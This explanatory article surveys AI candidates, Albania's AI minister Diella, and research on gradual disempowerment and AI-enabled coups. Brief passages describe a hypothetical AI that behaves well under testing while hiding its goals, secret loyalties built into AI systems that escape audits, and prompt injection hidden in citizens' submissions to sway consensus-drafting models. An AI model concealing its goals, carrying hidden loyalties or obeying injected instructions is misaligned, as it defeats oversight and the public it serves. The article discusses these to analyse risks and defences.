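# Public fear of AI in political power, and how researchers' warnings about it are received

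## What "AI in political power" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) has entered politics both as a tool of government and as a would-be officeholder. Over the past decade, artists, activists and businesspeople have presented AI systems to voters as candidates, and in September 2025 the Albanian government gave one system, Diella, the title of minister. Since the 1950s, researchers have warned against giving machines power over people, in recent years through open letters. The phrase "AI in political power" is used for all of this, which causes confusion because a chatbot on a ballot paper has little in common with a machine that nobody can switch off. Someone could reasonably worry about the second without taking the first seriously.

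### Six situations

At least six situations go by the name.

- An AI candidate or AI official bears the name while a human being holds the legal post. In the British general election of 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve"; according to Rappler, the Electoral Commission said that Endacott, not any AI version of him, would be the member of parliament if he won.
- A human politician promises to follow an AI's output. McFarland (2026), in *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*, reports on Victor Miller of Wyoming, who calls himself a "meat avatar" and has pledged to give his decisions, should he win office, to a chatbot with the name VIC.
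- A public agency leaves routine decisions to software. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices on the strength of an automated calculation that averaged their yearly income.
- AI systems take control against people's wishes, which researchers call loss of control. The usual example is imaginary: a system behaves well under test, hides what it is after, and later acts too fast for anyone to correct it.
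- People lose influence through many small, voluntary handovers, or gradual disempowerment. Ministries, firms and courts each adopt software because it is cheaper and better than staff, until votes and protests no longer change much.
- A person or small group uses AI to take or keep power unlawfully, an AI-enabled power seizure. A president might replace soldiers who could refuse an order with machines that will not.

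AI rule in the strict sense means that AI systems, not people, make binding political decisions. It could come about through a politician keeping a promise to hand decisions to AI, or through automation, a takeover or gradual drift. Having an AI minister does not by itself amount to AI rule.

AI candidates, pledges like Miller's and automated agencies already exist, and reporters can observe them directly. A state-scale loss of control or a coup that depends on AI is still a forecast. Gradual disempowerment is harder to place in either group. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of large-scale dangers, treats gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent behind it and no defining event. If that is right, nobody will be able to say exactly when it began, and journalists will have trouble reporting on it.

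### A title and the authority behind it

Delegated authority means the decisions that an AI system actually makes or determines, whatever its title. Robodebt had a lot of this authority without any title, while a system with a grand title can have almost none. Miller's latest campaign shows how much a system's title and authority can differ.

In May 2026 Miller applied to enter the Republican primary for the United States Senate under his first name alone. The state's chief election official, Chuck Gray, rejected the application. The Wyoming Secretary of State's press release, *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026), cites the rules on ballot names and says Miller never sent a conforming application after Gray's office asked him to resubmit and clarify that he was a qualified elector rather than a bot. On May 29 a federal court declined to issue a temporary restraining order because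 it found Miller unlikely to succeed on the merits. He then amended his complaint, and in June the case was still open. News headlines, such as Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026), matched the title of the press release more than its text. Meanwhile Miller's nephew Landon, who had announced the same pledge to VIC, did register for a seat on the Cheyenne city council. Wyoming had rejected Miller's application over his name but accepted a candidate who made the pledge, which is the part that would move authority to a machine.

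Even then, it is unclear how much authority would pass to the AI. Voters could not easily force a councillor to keep such a pledge, and the supplier can withdraw the software. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shut VIC down in 2024, according to Wyoming Public Media, and Miller has since worked on his own system.

A reader who sees a headline about an AI official would do well to find out which decisions the system makes, whether a person can overrule it and ever does, and who is responsible for the result. Albania gave its AI system, Diella, a title before these questions were answered. *Experimenting with algorithmic governance* (Battista and Rivas-de-Roca, 2025), a reflective essay on Diella, describes the extent of human supervision as unclear.

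Warnings need the same test. Pointing out the human behind an AI minister makes the headline less alarming, but it doesn't address much of the research literature, which is about authority shifting to AI while people keep their titles. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical state where humans hold every title and politicians still pass the laws, but they rely on AI systems to advise them on what to pass, to draft it, and even to tell them what the law is. Conversely, the existence of an AI minister so far shows only that an AI has been given a title, which doesn't prove that machines are taking over.

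### Why the law wants a human candidate

Electoral law generally requires a candidate to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine, partly because standing for election is a right that the law gives to people. The Carter Center's *Election Obligations & Standards Database* quotes a code of good practice from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, under which universal suffrage means in principle that "all human beings" may vote and stand. The law then adds conditions such as age, citizenship and registration, none of which software can meet. When Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024, Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) stated that only qualified electors can be candidates, and that Miller is a registered voter and VIC is not.

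The other part is liability. Green (2024), a legal commentator responding to rumours about invented human candidates, notes in *What if a parliamentary candidate did not exist?* that much of Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 assumes that the candidate exists. Someone who knowingly gives a returning officer a false name for a candidate commits an offence, but nobody can prosecute the fictional candidate, and it is not obvious how a court would apply the provisions that void an election for a candidate's corruption. Green was not writing about AI, but the same difficulty applies, since a court can fine, jail or unseat Endacott but not AI Steve.

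These rules ensure that a human holds the title and is answerable. They do not cover delegated authority, because they do not govern whose advice that person takes or how unquestioningly they follow it.

### Drift and seizure

Two papers of 2025 set out how people could lose political power to AI, or through it, without any machine ever standing for office.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. One is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is easier to miss because it has never been absent: these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government needs taxes from people who work, soldiers who might refuse to fire, and officials who use some discretion in applying the law, so it has to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, that need fades. The paper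 compares the result with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so can listen to them less. Competition is enough to bring this about, even if no AI system plots anything, because firms and governments that insist on keeping humans in place fall behind those that do not. Lost influence in one area also leads to losses in others, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect this condition to be effectively irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

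People might notice what was happening and object. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this objection forcefully in *Why do we need social singularity?* He points out that the feedback in such scenarios always makes matters worse and never slows them, so a whole society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The history of strikes, bans and political reversals gives little reason to expect such calm. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection. They answer that pressure in one domain undermines resistance in the others, and that a state with AI-run policing could predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect. That seems a fair answer for the late stages, but it is much weaker for the early ones, when citizens still have votes that count and officials can still decline to buy the software. The disagreement is therefore largely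 about whether people will object while objecting still works, which is one reason to care about what the public fears and whom it believes. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group deliberately seize power. People who want to overthrow a government, or unlawfully stay at the head of one, have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. AI that matches or beats human experts at fighting, planning and administration would remove that need. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems openly loyal to them. Developers could build secret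 loyalties into AI systems, and these might escape testing and then spread as armies and agencies adopted the systems. Or a few people inside a company or government could have exclusive access to systems far stronger than anyone else's. To prevent this, the three researchers propose AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and a rule that no person or office controls the most capable systems alone.

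Both papers assume that power has stayed within bounds partly because those who held it needed other people's cooperation. They differ on whether anyone intends to remove that limit, which affects what defences would help. In a deliberate seizure of power, the AI may do exactly what it is told, so research that makes AI more obedient, a natural defence against loss of control, could make a coup easier. Spreading access among rival institutions guards against a coup but does nothing to slow a drift in which all of those institutions are automating at once.

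### Four charges in one word

Critics of public warnings about AI often call them alarmist. The word can mean four different accusations, and evidence for one may not support another.

A critic may mean that the warning is insincere, and that the speaker issues it for money, attention or an advantage over competitors. Evidence for or against this comes from the speaker's conduct, such as whether they say the same in private and whether they have given up a salary or a product because of the danger. A financial interest is a reason to look more closely, but it proves little on its own, since people can profit from a warning they fully believe.

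Someone who calls a warning ill-informed is questioning the competence of the person who gave it. Warnings about AI in government draw on knowledge of both AI systems and how states and publics behave, and few people know both subjects well. Credentials help somewhat in judging competence, but a better check is whether the warning describes existing systems and institutions correctly. Jedlička makes this kind of criticism when he complains that gradual scenarios use sociology and political science only superficially. He is partly criticizing a team that includes machine-learning researchers from Montreal and Toronto.

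It is easy to check whether a prediction with a date was false, but most warnings say only that something could happen. If a researcher puts the chance of a disaster within ten years at one in ten, ten years without one is the outcome the researcher thought most likely, and it counts only slightly against the estimate. A long series of such forecasts, or the intermediate steps that a scenario predicts, provides more evidence. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and ruin it by withdrawing their money. Conversely, a warning can turn out false because governments acted on it.

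Finally, a critic may accept that the danger is real but think the alarm is out of proportion to it. This judgment depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, the downsides of the measures the speaker demands, and the nearer harms that get less attention in the meantime. Evidence on these points narrows the dispute, but two people who agreed on all of them could still disagree about how much to give up to avoid a small chance of a permanent loss.

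None of the charges implies the others. A company may exaggerate a real danger for profit, and a sincere expert may be wrong.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A case study, such as an account of one AI candidate's campaign, can establish what happened and who made the decisions. A single case can refute a claim that something never happens, but it cannot show how common the thing is. Content analysis is the systematic coding of many texts, by people or software, to measure what they say and how they say it. Researchers often use it to count frames. A frame is the angle from which a news report presents an event, including what the problem is and who is responsible. For example, a report can present the Wyoming dispute as an official barring an AI or as a man arguing about his first name. Content analysis can measure how often reports use a threat frame, which presents AI chiefly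 as a danger to people or institutions, but not whether readers absorbed it. Surveys record what people say they fear or would accept. Their answers vary with the wording of the questions, and most respondents have never dealt with an AI official, so a survey is weak evidence of what they would do if they met one. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts, such as the same warning attributed to a scientist or to a company. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a reliable difference in the answers to the text, which makes this the best of these methods for showing cause. However, it usually measures the effect of one short text, minutes after reading, on people who know they are in a study. Years of headlines may have quite different effects.

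## AI candidates and what they would have decided

Between 2001 and 2026, artists, programmers and businesspeople in at least eight countries put forward an AI system, or something loosely called one, for public office. Four of the eight best-known systems never appeared on a ballot. For the other four, a person stood as the legal candidate and promised, with varying firmness, to act on the software's output. None of them won. The systems' founders had to describe how a machine would govern, and most explained at length how their system would collect opinions but said little about how it would choose between them.

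| System | Builder | Legal candidate | What it would have decided | Tie to voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiktoria Cukt, Poland, 2001 | CUKT, a group of artists | None | Her own opinions, compiled from users' entries | Anyone could add views online | Not on the ballot |
| SAM, New Zealand, 2017 | Nick Gerritsen, Walter Langelaar and the firm Touch Tech | None | Positions meant to reflect public opinion | Conversation on social media | Never stood |
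| Alisa, Russia, 2018 | Yandex | None | Unspecified "rational decisions" | None | Not on the ballot |
| "AI mayor", Tama, Japan, 2018 and 2022 | Michihito Matsuda, later the AI Party | Michihito Matsuda in 2018, Jumbo Matsuda in 2022 | City policy | Analysis of residents' opinions and requests | 4,013 votes and third place in 2018; third place in 2022 |
| Leader Lars, Denmark, 2022 | Computer Lars, an artists' collective | None | The programme of the Synthetic Party | Training on fringe-party texts; open chat | Not on the ballot |
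| AI Steve, Brighton, 2024 | Neural Voice, Steve Endacott's company | Endacott | Draft policies for Endacott to support | Local volunteers score the drafts | 179 votes |
| VIC, Cheyenne, 2024 | Victor Miller, using ChatGPT | Miller | All the mayor's decisions | None between elections | 327 votes |
| Gaitana, Colombia, 2026 | Young members of a Senú community | Carlos Redondo Rincón and Luz Rincón | Little: it sorts proposals and summarises bills | Online vote, with at least 100 approvals | Under 3,000 votes |

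### From Wiktoria Cukt to Leader Lars

Artists in Gdańsk who called themselves the Central Office of Technical Culture, or CUKT in Polish, invented Wiktoria Cukt and put her forward for president under the slogan "Politicians are unnecessary". The campaign is usually dated to 2001, although Poland elected a president in 2000 and only a parliament in 2001. She was never a registered candidate. Her views came from a program called Citizen's Election Software, through which internet users could add opinions and change her appearance. The program was very different from a modern AI system. As president, she would have held whatever views users typed in. The artists meant the project as a criticism of politics, so they didn't need to work out what she would do when two users disagreed.

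Nick Gerritsen was more serious about his AI candidate. In 2017 he presented SAM, a chatbot he developed in Wellington with the university researcher Walter Langelaar and the software company Touch Tech. Silvija Vuković, who wrote about AI candidates for the political science blog The Loop in 2024, reports that Gerritsen called SAM the "politician of the future" and a neutral representative of all New Zealanders. The group planned to enter SAM in the 2020 general election, but it never stood. The project changed its name to Parker Politics in 2023.

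Alisa was the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex. Vuković calls it only a "potential candidate" for the 2018 presidential election, with the promise of a system based on "rational decisions made on the basis of clear algorithms". Alisa was not on the March 2018 ballot, which listed eight human candidates. The claim still circulating online that it lost to Vladimir Putin but took a large share of the vote is false, and the press reports cited for it date from December 2017, three months before the election.

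Michihito Matsuda got further because he put himself on the ballot, running for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in April 2018 as the human proxy of a humanoid robot. The AI was to gather residents' opinions and requests, analyse them, and produce policies that would benefit the majority. Matsuda called it a new form of direct democracy. According to Vuković, he thought elections would become unnecessary once AI could "automatically detect the political will of every single person" in a country. He came third of three candidates with 4,013 votes. A policy that suits most residents may be very hard on some of them, and knowing everyone's wishes does not settle how much weight to give those who lose out.

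A local AI Party, founded in Tokyo in 2019, carried on the idea. Its candidate in Tama in April 2022, Jumbo Matsuda, also finished third, and a candidate under the name "AI Mayor" came 17th of 56 in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. The party's one success came in March 2024, when its nominee Tsukasa Yuji won a seat on the town assembly of Kosaka, in northern Japan. The party claims to leave all its policy-making to AI, so on paper the new councillor is the closest there has been to an elected representative with an AI-written programme. It is unclear how much the AI determines the councillor's votes, and one member of a small assembly has little power over what the town does.

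In Denmark, the artists' collective Computer Lars founded the Synthetic Party in May 2022, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars. The collective trained the chatbot on texts that Danish fringe parties had published since 1970, hoping to represent the roughly one-fifth of Danes who do not vote. This relied on the large assumption that non-voters want what fringe parties wanted. Members of the public could argue with Lars on the chat service Discord, but they had no formal way to overrule it. A new party needed about 20,000 declarations of support to enter that year's parliamentary election, and the Synthetic Party fell far short.

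In early 2025 the collective invited AI parties from Japan, Finland, Sweden and elsewhere, along with SAM's successor and a revived Wiktoria Cukt, to an art gallery in Aarhus, where the participants signed a joint resolution on algorithmic governance. At the time, the movement consisted largely of artists and a few enthusiasts.

### Brighton and Cheyenne

Steve Endacott, who stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as AI Steve, had a commercial interest as chairman of Neural Voice, the company that made the software. His plan was more concrete than those of earlier projects. Residents could talk to AI Steve at any hour, and the system would turn their suggestions into draft policies. Local volunteers, whom Endacott called validators, would score the drafts, and he promised to support the ones they approved in Parliament. This would give voters some control between elections, which few of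 the earlier projects had attempted. It would also give considerable power to whoever recruited the validators, since a few hundred people who enjoy scoring policies may not be representative of a constituency. In the July 2024 election, Endacott received 179 votes, about 0.3 percent of the total.

Victor Miller's plan for Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, would have given a machine more authority than any other plan on the list. VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, was a customised version of ChatGPT. Miller promised it would make all the mayor's decisions while he attended the meetings and signed the papers. No panel of residents would have checked the chatbot's decisions, so anyone who disliked one would have had to wait for the next election.

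Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, objected to this candidacy too, but Laramie County treated Miller rather than VIC as the candidate, and his name stayed on the ballot. More importantly, OpenAI shut VIC down in the middle of the campaign because its rules forbade campaigning with its chatbot. If Miller had already been mayor, a company in California with no duty to the people of Cheyenne could have removed the city's decision-maker overnight for its own reasons. Miller received 327 of roughly 11,000 votes in the August primary. He and his nephew renewed the pledge in 2026, which suggests that neither the result nor the loss of the software discouraged them.

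### Gaitana

Colombia's Gaitana IA (the letters stand for AI in Spanish) is the most carefully worked out of these projects. It is named after an indigenous woman who fought the Spanish conquerors in the sixteenth century. Its co-founder Natalia Aase told The Bogotá Post that members of the Senú community of Reparo Torrente, in the coastal town of Coveñas, developed it when they were between 14 and 25 years old. On March 8, 2026, Carlos Redondo Rincón, a mechatronics engineer from the community, ran under its name for the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist, ran under its name for the House of Representatives in the northern department of Sucre. Redondo sought one of two special indigenous seats in the Senate, which has 103 members and a single nationwide constituency, according to LLYC's *Informe elecciones de Congreso Colombia 2026* (2026).

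The team looked at democratic models abroad, including Norway's, and concluded that their own community already had one that worked. Men, women and young people gather around tables to discuss an issue, such as women's health or local fishing, and look for a consensus. Gaitana was meant to hold these discussions online, for anyone in Colombia.

A citizen would sign up through a link and propose a subject or a measure. The software would organise the proposals. It would also summarise bills before Congress and post them on the platform, according to Choi (최), a reporter for the South Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*. Members would then vote, and Ethereum, a public blockchain, would store the result in a shared record that nobody could change unnoticed. Aase said at least 100 people had to approve a decision. Redondo and Rincón were then to take the result to Congress.

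Choi and Aase differ on how tightly the platform would have bound the candidates. In Choi's account, the two candidates pledged every vote in Congress to the platform's conclusions. Aase described a looser commitment, in which the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws" after a consensus, and she insisted that humans led the project. In both accounts, the AI has a limited role. Aase distinguished it from ChatGPT, saying that it only organises what users provide, so the decisions would have come from the people who voted online.

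Sorting and summarising still carry some authority. Most members would vote on the summary without reading the bill, so whoever summarises a long tax law in three sentences has some influence over what people think of it. The blockchain protects the record of the vote, but it can't be used to check whether the summary was fair. Aase defended the threshold of 100 by arguing that nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. But anonymity also makes it hard to be sure that they are a hundred different people, unless the platform checks identities strictly. A hundred approvals is also a very low bar for directing a senator whom voters across the whole country may elect.

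Choi reports that the National Electoral Council first refused to register the AI as a candidate because this would be unconstitutional. It later accepted a "hybrid model" in which humans act as the legal representatives and AI supports their decisions. Laramie County made much the same distinction in 2024. Choi considers the approval the world's first official recognition of an AI in effect steering a legislator's vote. That seems too strong, since the system's users do the voting.

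Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 percent of those cast for the indigenous seat, and neither candidate entered Congress. The Bogotá Post takes this as a sign that many people remain sceptical of the digital approach. That may be true, but a new list from one small community would probably have struggled with any programme, and it is impossible to tell from the vote count whether people distrusted the software or did not know the candidates.

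### Could software know what voters want?

Gaitana needed people to vote on each question, while Matsuda hoped for software that could predict their wishes without a vote each time. Researchers have begun to test a limited version of Matsuda's idea. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, studies "digital twins", AI agents that learn a person's political preferences and predict that person's view of proposals he or she has not yet considered.

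The data came from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. They also gave their age, sex, location and political orientation. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors trained six language models on part of these choices and tested them on the rest. They compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that a left-wing volunteer always chooses Lula's proposals and a right-wing one always chooses Bolsonaro's. The models predicted individual choices more accurately than the rule. Using a model to supplement a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

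The idea that software can pick up wishes that a party label misses therefore has some support. But the bundle rule is easy to beat, because few people agree with their own side on everything. The volunteers were also choosing among proposals that politicians had already written. A mayor has to decide on matters that appear in nobody's programme, often with a budget that rules out the most popular answer, and that takes more than predicting preferences well.

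Another chapter of the thesis covers attacks on language models that read many people's opinions and draft a statement of consensus. An attacker can amplify one view or suppress another through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model inside what looks like an ordinary contribution. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on material from a 2023 British deliberation experiment and examined how their success varied with the balance of opinion and the style of rhetoric. He also worked on defences that detect injected text and put opinions into a structured form. If Aase is right that Gaitana only organises what users submit, it may be less exposed than a chatbot that composes the consensus itself. With a system like VIC, which was to read whatever reached the mayor's office and then decide, a resident could try to win a planning dispute by hiding instructions in a letter.

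### An AI-run super PAC

AI can also take part in politics without an AI candidate. In the United States, a super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. On September 22, 2026, the New Hampshire activist Aaron Day launched a super PAC called StarkFreedom. Griffiths (2026) reports in *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* that the group planned to spend up to $2.5 million in four competitive Senate races and said AI would power its research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations.

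Day had already used AI this way in court. He wanted to run for the Senate himself as an independent, but the state twice turned him down because he had not registered to vote in Nashua, where he had recently moved. He sued without a lawyer. Connecticut Public's *Independent candidate gets preliminary win in fight* (2026) quotes his email to supporters: "My legal team was AI." A magistrate judge sided with him in August, and on August 31 a federal judge ordered the state to accept his declaration. According to NHPR's *Judge clears way for independent U.S. Senate candidate* (2026), the order rests on the principle that states may regulate election procedure but may not add personal qualifications to those in the Constitution. If other courts follow this reasoning, voter registration will no longer keep anyone out of a Senate race. A chatbot would still be ineligible because it is not a citizen,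 and the Constitution requires senators to have been citizens for at least nine years.

In the end Day did not run. StarkFreedom planned to help the Democrats by supporting third-party candidates who might take more votes from Republicans than the margin between the two main parties. In New Hampshire it chose Edmond LaPlante, a mechanic and Marine Corps veteran who chairs the state's Constitution Party. LaPlante said in NHPR's *Conversations with the candidates* (2026) that his own priority was to hold Congress to the powers listed in the Constitution. A Rasmussen poll in early September put LaPlante at 2 percent and Day at 4. Day asked his supporters to switch to LaPlante, and pointed out that 4 percent of the vote would earn the Constitution Party its own ballot line for 2028. Day could also cite his own 2016 Senate race as a precedent. He received nearly 18,000 votes and the Republican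 lost by 1,017, though Griffiths notes that nobody can tell how Day's voters would otherwise have voted, or whether they would have voted at all.

The plan did not change who won in New Hampshire. The Democrat Chris Pappas defeated the Republican John E. Sununu by 55.9 percent to 42.1 percent, a margin of almost 88,000 votes, according to *Chris Pappas wins New Hampshire 2026 Senate election* (CBS News, 2026). The other candidates together received about 2 percent, so LaPlante cannot have reached 4 percent. Sununu would have lost even if he had received all of those votes.

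StarkFreedom is a weak example of AI in power, because Day chose the aim, the enemy and the candidate, and the only evidence of how much work the software did is his group's own account. It is a better example of AI letting a few people do what once took many, which worries Davidson and colleagues in a far more serious setting. A spoiler campaign used to need lawyers, pollsters and writers, any of whom might have objected, but Day says he beat the state's lawyers with a laptop.

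### The appeal to distrust

Founders of quite different projects have justified them in similar ways, saying that politicians are corrupt, self-interested or incompetent and that a machine would not be. Matsuda called humans corrupt and "stupid". Redondo told reporters that human ego produces corruption and that AI would remove it from politics entirely. The Albanian government made a similar promise about Diella, its AI minister.

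Vuković argues that this is a technological form of populism. Populists divide society into a corrupt elite and a good people, and claim to express the people's will directly. Promoters of AI candidates do the same when they promise a system that has no interests of its own, listens to everybody and bypasses the institutions that the elite controls. The founders appear as uncorrupted outsiders. She thinks chatbots suit the role particularly well because they can talk to each voter separately, adapt their style to that person and create a sense of closeness with thousands of people at once, which no human candidate could do.

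Vuković then disputes the premise that AI is neutral. People with opinions build these systems, which depend on data that the public often cannot inspect. She cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks in less than a day in 2016, and research that placed ChatGPT left of centre, close to the Green parties of Germany and the Netherlands. A chatbot politician may therefore have a political bias while its promoters present it as impartial. She wants citizens to learn about AI's connection with politics and warns that liberal democracy is otherwise at risk.

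The founders would answer that they are repairing representation. Gerritsen wanted SAM to speak for all New Zealanders, and Matsuda presented constant consultation as direct democracy. Aase's reply is the most persuasive, because it does not require the machine to be wise or neutral. She too set out to prevent corruption, but her remedy was to spread each decision over at least a hundred people and keep a public record of it. This is close to the ordinary democratic habit of not trusting any one person with too much power, and it would make sense with much simpler software. The Synthetic Party fits the argument badly for a different reason, which is that its founders never claimed Leader Lars was objective and built it from the texts of parties that openly disagreed with one another.

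Vuković's criticism is therefore strongest against founders who ask people to trust the machine itself, as Matsuda did and as Miller's pledge does in practice. Voters may have good reasons to be tired of dishonest politicians, but letting VIC decide would have replaced an official whom the city can question and vote out with a product whose workings neither Miller nor the voters could examine. These campaigns give less support to Vuković's warning about liberal democracy. If distrust of politicians were enough to elect an AI candidate, one of them should have won more than a few thousand votes by now. Polls have found far more sympathy for the general idea than any of these ballots did, so people may like the thought of replacing politicians but not want the particular replacement on offer.

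## The Albanian AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that his government already used, without needing voters' approval. He promised that Diella would make public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts, "100% free of corruption". Fourteen months later the government was still preparing to build the procurement system in which Diella was to work, and prosecutors were investigating the former head of the agency that made Diella.

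### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models. The first version answered written questions and directed people to the right service. A later version added an animated avatar in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. According to government figures reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, Diella had 972,000 interactions up to September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp. The website's existing software still produced those documents, so the stamp overstates Diella's role.

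The promotion rested on two presidential decrees. On September 12, 2025, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama to a fourth term and making him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" called Diella. A second decree, on September 15, appointed the cabinet and repeated that responsibility. Neither decree listed Diella among the ministers in the ordinary way. The government's website nevertheless presented Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (2026) reports that Diella had no ministry, building, staff or budget of its own.

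Rama had a political reason to choose procurement. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission's annual reports repeatedly cite corruption in Albania's public contracts. Rama has often called Albania "a country of cousins", where personal ties make it hard for officials to be impartial. When he announced the appointment, he said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

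On September 18 the government played parliament a video of the avatar. In its scripted speech, the avatar disclaimed all personal ambition and promised decisions without favouritism or nepotism. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The governing Socialists then approved the cabinet while the opposition stayed out of the vote. The protest was understandable, because an argument about the video displaced the debate on a new government, and the video did not explain how the software worked.

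The publicity continued in October, when Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament. He had made similar announcements before. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* lists a TikTok ban that left the app easy to reach, a plan for a Vatican-style state for the Bektashi Muslim order, and camps that were meant for migrants intercepted by Italy but had received only a few dozen men.

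### What Diella did with tenders

Rama has answered the charge that he handed government to a machine by saying he never delegated final decisions. In remarks quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), he said Diella's responsibility was to process data and give answers quickly. In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, published on the Albanian Government's website, he said the commission responsible for each tender would still make the final decision, using information from Diella. He added that auditors could trace every step and that anyone could check the process by hand.

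That is a reasonable way to use software in procurement, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of tenders entirely free of corruption, because if a human commission decides, its members can still favour relatives. In the same speech, Rama claimed that Albania had reached "an advanced stage" of moving all procurement to AI, and that a very high share of the work no longer involved people.

Later statements by Rama and his government make this hard to believe. In late May 2026, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama denied that Diella was asleep and said that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, which the World Bank had just cleared. He said the government was now ready to start building an electronic procurement system with AI. In September the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders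 was still unclear almost a year after the appointment. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that the specifications had only just been finished. In November Rama again said that the government was ready to start building the system.

Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more favourable verdict in a December 2025 analysis, crediting Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, according to the Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2026). It is unclear what they could have measured, because the system's specifications had not yet been finalised. They may have been crediting Diella with the effects of other digital reforms. The German broadcaster DW found that, after the initial excitement, the avatar on e-Albania was still greeting users with simple answers.

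Diella therefore had a cabinet title, but no one has shown that it was given authority over tenders. Its case doesn't support the fear that a machine governs Albania, nor does it show that an AI official would be safe, because the government has not yet let one do the job. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was too early to assess Diella properly, and events later that year added little evidence.

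### The inquiry into AKSHI

AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, is at the centre of a large procurement scandal. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, suspects senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

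In August 2025, the month before Diella's appointment, men using a car with a police siren seized Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur. He later said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group allegedly profiting from the tenders organised the abduction, according to 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, which reports on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), another network of journalists.

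Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025) reports BIRN's finding that one of the accused businessmen founded one of AKSHI's contractors in September 2023 with about €10 in capital. By the end of that year, the company had declared revenue of 242.4 million lek, almost 96 percent of it profit before tax.

In December 2025 prosecutors placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Published accounts disagree about whether Karçanaj was then indicted. *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, in the newsletter The Albanian Mechanism, says she was indicted after her arrest on December 16. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which follows OCCRP, reported in August that the director and deputy faced charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation,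 but that nobody had yet been indicted. The second account is more careful, though the disagreement may come largely from translation, since prosecutors can formally accuse a suspect long before they send a case to trial. In early November 2026, Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* described her as reporting to prosecutors under a court order while they continued to investigate.

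Investigators have found no evidence that anyone used Diella for irregularities, and its development was not among the suspect tenders. A story that Diella had taken bribes was false. But the inquiry weakens Rama's argument that software is incorruptible because it has no relatives or friends, since the people who maintain it do. If the allegations are true, Rama entrusted the prevention of rigged tenders to an agency whose leaders were rigging them. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told OCCRP that even the most advanced system depends on those who build it, supply its data and check its results.

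### Who answers for its decisions

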